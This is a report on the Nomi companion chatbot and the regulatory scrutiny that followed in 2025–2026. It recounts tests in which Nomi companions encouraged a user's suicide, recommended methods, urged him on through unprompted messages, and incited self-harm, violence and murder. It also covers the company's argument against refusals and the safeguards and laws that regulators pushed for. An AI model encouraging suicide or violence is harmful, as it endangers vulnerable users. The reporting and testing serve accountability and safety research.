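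Under Australian codes that took effect on 9 March 2026, a companion chatbot must either stop producing sexually explicit and similar material or use appropriate age assurance. A company that defies a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. A week before the deadline, Nomi said it planned to comply but gave no details, according to Reuters' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026). In findings published on 23 March, eSafety reported that Nomi had committed to ["implementing further age assurance functionality"]. By then Character.AI had introduced age checks for Australian users, and Chub AI had withdrawn from the country.

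There is no public evidence that Glimpse AI had kept this promise by December 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists eSafety's March findings as interim and the case as still under investigation. The company may have added a check for Australians without announcing it, since a local change would satisfy the codes. In February 2026, Apple announced tighter age checks for Australians who download adult apps. Those could stop a child from installing Nomi on an iPhone but would not apply to the website.

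## Suicide conversations and regulators' questions, 2025 and 2026

Nomi's unfiltered conversation drew wide criticism in February 2025, when Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that two Nomi companions had encouraged a man to kill himself. He was testing the app and was not at risk. Other testers soon also got dangerous replies, and by the end of the year US attorneys general and Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, had written to Glimpse AI.

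### The Nowatzki conversations

Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old in Minnesota, hosts a podcast of dramatic readings from his conversations with chatbots. He pushes the chatbots into absurd situations, partly to "mark off the dangerous spots". With his wife's consent, he created a Nomi called Erin, set the relationship to romantic and talked to it for five months. He invented a love triangle and told Erin that the other woman had shot and killed it. Erin replied that a dead character could not keep talking, so he told it to communicate from the afterlife.

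In late January 2025, he wrote that he wanted to be where Erin was, and the Nomi agreed that he should. He asked whether that meant killing himself. The Nomi still agreed, answered his questions about how to do it, and urged him on when he claimed to be losing courage.

Futurism's *Alarms Raised* pointed out that Nowatzki had crafted this scenario himself. An invitation to follow is a fairly natural next line for a language model to write in a story about a lover calling from beyond the grave. Nowatzki called the app a "yes-and machine", after the rule in improvised theatre that an actor accepts whatever a partner offers.

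He then tested whether the story was to blame. In early February he made a second Nomi, left it on default settings and wrote about despair and thoughts of suicide. Within six prompts it was recommending methods. He had also turned on proactive messages, and the next day he found two that supported his supposed plan and told him not to doubt himself. Glimpse AI had advertised this feature as having "zero scripts", with messages based on what Nomis "are actually thinking about or doing" (quoted in Raicu's 2025 ethics case study, *Chatbots and Agency*). More likely, the model was continuing the previous day's conversation, which was in its input.

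The second trial shows that a user did not need an elaborate fiction or a specially configured Nomi to get this result. It also suggests that the failure was not very rare. If Nomi's safeguards had stopped 95% of such conversations, the chance of two failures in two attempts would have been 1 in 400, provided Nowatzki did not leave out attempts that went well. But one person ran both trials, and he was looking for a failure, so they cannot give a rate for ordinary users. Someone in real distress might also write quite differently. The trials do not show how such replies would affect a person at risk, although Pat Pataranutaporn, who researches chatbots and mental health at the MIT Media Lab, told Guo that the replies could be the nudge that leads a depressed person to suicide.

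A company representative wrote to Guo that "malicious users" could still try to get around Nomi's "natural prosocial instincts". That reasonably describes what happened with Erin, but it hardly fits the second conversation, in which Nowatzki simply said he was suicidal.

### Earlier complaints and later tests

Guo found that several users had already raised the subject on Nomi's Discord server. In November 2023, one wrote that a Nomi had enthusiastically joined a suicide pact, then backed down when the user pressed it. The user did not answer Guo's request for comment, so the post is weak evidence of what the Nomi wrote, but it is better evidence that the company had some warning 14 months before Nowatzki's first case. Glimpse AI did not respond directly when Guo asked what it had done about such reports.

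After an anonymous tip, a researcher on AI companions tested the free version of Nomi, which allowed 50 messages a day. In *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks* (Ciriello, 2025), he reported that the chatbot gave detailed instructions for all three and escalated his most extreme requests. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1041* groups five reports about Nomi from this period. Only Guo's and Ciriello's appear to be original, and the other three reprint or retell Ciriello's.

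Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test Nomi, Character.AI, Replika and other companions. In *AI Companions Decoded* (Common Sense Media, 2025), it rated such companions "Unacceptable" for minors. Testers easily got around age limits and elicited sexual exchanges and suggestions that users harm themselves or others. The published summary combines the products' results, so it does not show how often Nomi failed or whether Nomi did worse than Replika.

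Cardinell replied that Nomi was for adults only. He supported stronger age checks as long as they "fully maintain user privacy and anonymity", Egypt Independent reported, and said adult users had found meaningful support in the app. His reply answers the concern about children, if the checks work, but not the concern about adults such as Nowatzki, who was 46.

In September 2025 Samuel McCarthy, an Australian IT professional, reportedly posed as a 15-year-old and recorded a Nomi encouraging him to murder his father. The AI Incident Database lists this as a separate incident.

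All these testers were trying to make the app misbehave, and none published a success rate. But several people working separately got similar results over about eight months, so a fluke or a single badly configured character is unlikely to explain them.

### Censorship or guardrails

Nowatzki posted screenshots of his conversation with Erin on the Discord server. A volunteer moderator took them down and suggested that he contact the company. He asked the company for a "hard stop" whenever a conversation turned to suicide, or at least a message giving 988, the US suicide and crisis line. A support specialist replied with the remark about not censoring the AI's "language and thoughts", and added that the company also cared about suicide awareness. Nowatzki then lost access to the Discord chat for a week, without explanation.

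The company's better argument is that simple word blocks and blind refusals "have severe consequences of their own", as its representative told Guo. Cardinell had made the same case to TechCrunch in 2024. He said that some people probably download Nomi at one of the lowest points of their lives, and that the last thing he wanted was to reject them, because someone who feels heard may open up and think again. He also said many users had told him that their Nomi got them out of a situation where they wanted to harm themselves, or persuaded them to see a therapist.

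Refusals plausibly do harm. A person who has told nobody else about suicidal thoughts may take a canned refusal as one more rejection and not mention them again. The users' stories are weaker support. People whom a Nomi helped have good reason to tell its founder, but people it harmed are likely to leave, and some may die, so his conversations with users can't show which group is larger.

Meetali Jain, who directs the nonprofit Tech Justice Law Clinic, answered that what the company calls censorship is just guardrails, the filters, instructions and training that keep a model from producing harmful output. She is co-counsel in a lawsuit against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. Nowatzki told the company that its bots had no thoughts or feelings, so there was nothing wrong with censoring them. Jonathan May, who builds empathetic chatbots, called it irresponsible to try to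 ascribe a "self" to a model. These are good replies to the support specialist, but they don't answer Cardinell, who was worried about the user's feelings rather than the Nomi's.

A crisis-line message answers Cardinell's objection, because an app can show the number beside a reply and let the conversation continue, without rejecting anyone. Pataranutaporn pointed out that Google and social media already show such a message automatically. A filter would sometimes react to a murder mystery or a sad song, and a user might resent the interruption during a roleplay. But Cardinell says he wants Nomis to push people towards professional help, and a crisis line is a direct way to do it.

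The company could also let a Nomi talk about suicide but prevent it from encouraging suicide. It seems to intend something similar for other subjects. According to The Banner, the company programs Nomis to steer talk of sexual violence, child abuse and other crimes towards safer topics without breaking character. If this approach works reliably, it would keep most of what Cardinell values in unfiltered conversation.

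### The attorneys general's letter

Forty-two attorneys general wrote to "Nomi AI" and twelve other companies in December 2025, asking them to commit to sixteen changes by 16 January 2026. The signatories, listed in a Connecticut Attorney General press release (2025), included the attorneys general of New York and of Maryland, Glimpse AI's home state.

The letter was about "sycophantic and delusional" output. The Attorneys General listed deaths, hospitalisations and other harms that followed conversations with chatbots, but they did not link any of these to Nomi. They asked for safety tests before release, permanent on-screen warnings, independent audits and a recall of any product whose dangerous output a company could not stop. They also asked companies to separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue, which seems hard to do in a seven-person firm run by its founder.

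The attorneys general's definition of "delusional" is a larger problem for Nomi. It covers any output that is false or likely to mislead, and expressly includes "anthropomorphic outputs", which present the software as human-like. Glimpse AI's product depends on such output, as when a Nomi sends a selfie or describes its afternoon. On a literal reading of the letter, the attorneys general object to the product itself as well as to its failures. They probably had worse cases in mind, such as a chatbot insisting to someone losing touch with reality that it is a real person.

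The letter warned that companies might already be breaking state laws on defective products and deceptive practices, but it was not a lawsuit and imposed no penalty. No public reply from Glimpse AI is known, though the company may have answered privately, since the letter asked for replies by email.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Five of them had signed the letter. On the same day, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy seeking protection for users' private conversations in any sale of the business, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). No lawsuit against Glimpse AI over its Nomis' conversations appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

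### What Glimpse AI told eSafety

Australia's regulator, eSafety, got more detailed answers. On 16 October 2025 it sent legal notices to Glimpse AI and the makers of Character.AI, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected children. Companies that didn't respond risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. The questions covered July to September 2025, several months after Guo's story.

Glimpse AI had nobody dedicated to trust and safety, though it said its staff spent time on it. Eight months after Nowatzki asked for a crisis-line message, the company still did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm in their prompts.

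Glimpse AI red-teamed only some of its models, deliberately trying to make them misbehave in order to find weaknesses. The company said it held back models that failed its self-harm checks and tested its proprietary model with thousands of beta testers. It had once known the error rates of some of its safety tools but no longer recorded them, and it did not know the rates of others, so it may have had little idea how often the tools missed something.

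eSafety also asked which models had tools to check what users typed and what the models produced. Its written findings and its chart disagree about the second:

| Material | Models with no check on prompts | Models with no check on output, written findings | Models with no check on output, chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| New child sexual abuse material | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Self-harm | 50% | 17% | 83% |
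| Pornography | 50% | 33% | 67% |

The chart and the written findings disagree on self-harm and pornography, and someone seems to have swapped the share of models with checks and the share without. If Nomi used six models, either one or five of them lacked self-harm checks on output. The chart is more believable, because the written findings would mean that Glimpse AI, which allows erotic roleplay, checked output for pornography on more models than it checked for child sexual abuse material. Only eSafety, which has the original answers, can settle the matter.

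The result for prompts is consistent and probably matters more. Half of Nomi's models, including the proprietary one that probably writes the messages, had no self-harm check on prompts. The company said it used keyword blocklists on some of its image and video models, so it may have filtered requests for pictures but not messages about suicide.

Glimpse AI defended this to eSafety by saying that a well-trained language model learns to detect distress for itself and responds more "intuitively and empathetically". A good model may well be better than a list of forbidden words at recognising distress. But the company is then relying on the model that plays the character to notice when the character has gone wrong. It could keep that model and add a separate classifier, a program that only sorts messages into safe and unsafe and has no character to keep up.

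Users made few complaints, and Glimpse AI confirmed two reports about self-harm as breaches of its rules in the three months. Character.AI confirmed 642, or 321 times as many, but its app had about 425 times as many downloads, so Nomi's number is not unusually low for its size. Nomi's terms also did not specifically prohibit using the app to generate instructions for suicide, so some worrying conversations may not have counted as breaches.

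eSafety was more critical of how the company handled child sexual abuse material. The company suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly prompted for such material, which eSafety did not consider appropriate for unlawful content. The company also did not say that it reported the material to any authority, although US providers are legally required to do so.

eSafety did not verify Glimpse AI's answers. The company's admissions are more convincing than its assurances because it had no reason to claim falsely that a safeguard was missing. According to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*, Julie Inman Grant, the commissioner, has since argued that company assurances cannot establish whether safeguards are effective, and she wants regulators to have the power to examine the systems directly.

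### Changes and new laws

Glimpse AI later gave every Nomi a hidden instruction to reject child sexual abuse material and encouragement of self-harm. This addresses what went wrong in Nowatzki's trials. But the instruction is more text in the model's input, alongside the character's description and perhaps months of roleplay, so it makes a bad reply less likely and cannot rule one out. Repeating his second trial many times, with and without the instruction, would show how much it helps, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

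Chub AI had left Australia. Character.AI already referred users to support when they used certain terms about suicide, and said it was developing a tool to detect distress. Chai stopped free access in Australia and told eSafety it was introducing a system to refuse and redirect messages about self-harm.

Laws in New York and California now require some of what Nowatzki asked for. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users to crisis services. Both laws protect users in their state wherever the company is based, so they apply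 to Nomi.

If Glimpse AI had kept its practice of July to September 2025, it would have breached both. The hidden instruction telling a Nomi not to encourage self-harm would not be enough, because it does not give the user a number to call. The company may have added a referral since then, but it does not appear to have announced one. The reminders are awkward for a product marketed as having a soul, though they need not be frequent.

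California's law also lets injured users sue without waiting for a regulator, as Mills noted in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (2026). Before the bill passed, business groups opposed that right and asked for a clearer definition of a companion chatbot, according to The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law, assessment says* (2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, thought the bill as then written would violate the First Amendment. A few private lawsuits could threaten a company with seven staff and no investors more than a letter from 42 attorneys general would.

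The Australian codes that took effect in March 2026 also require companion chatbots to provide "appropriate crisis and mental health information and services". eSafety took its first enforcement action under the codes against an Argentina-based "nudify" service that had ignored the regulator's attempts to contact it. Glimpse AI, by contrast, had answered eSafety's notice and promised improvements.

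*Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) reports that the Australian Parliament passed a law on 25 November 2026 making technology companies responsible for preventing online harm. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the lower house had amended the bill to protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. If the final law kept that amendment, blocking explicit or dangerous replies would no longer be enough where children can access Nomi, because the emotional attachment itself would count as a possible harm.
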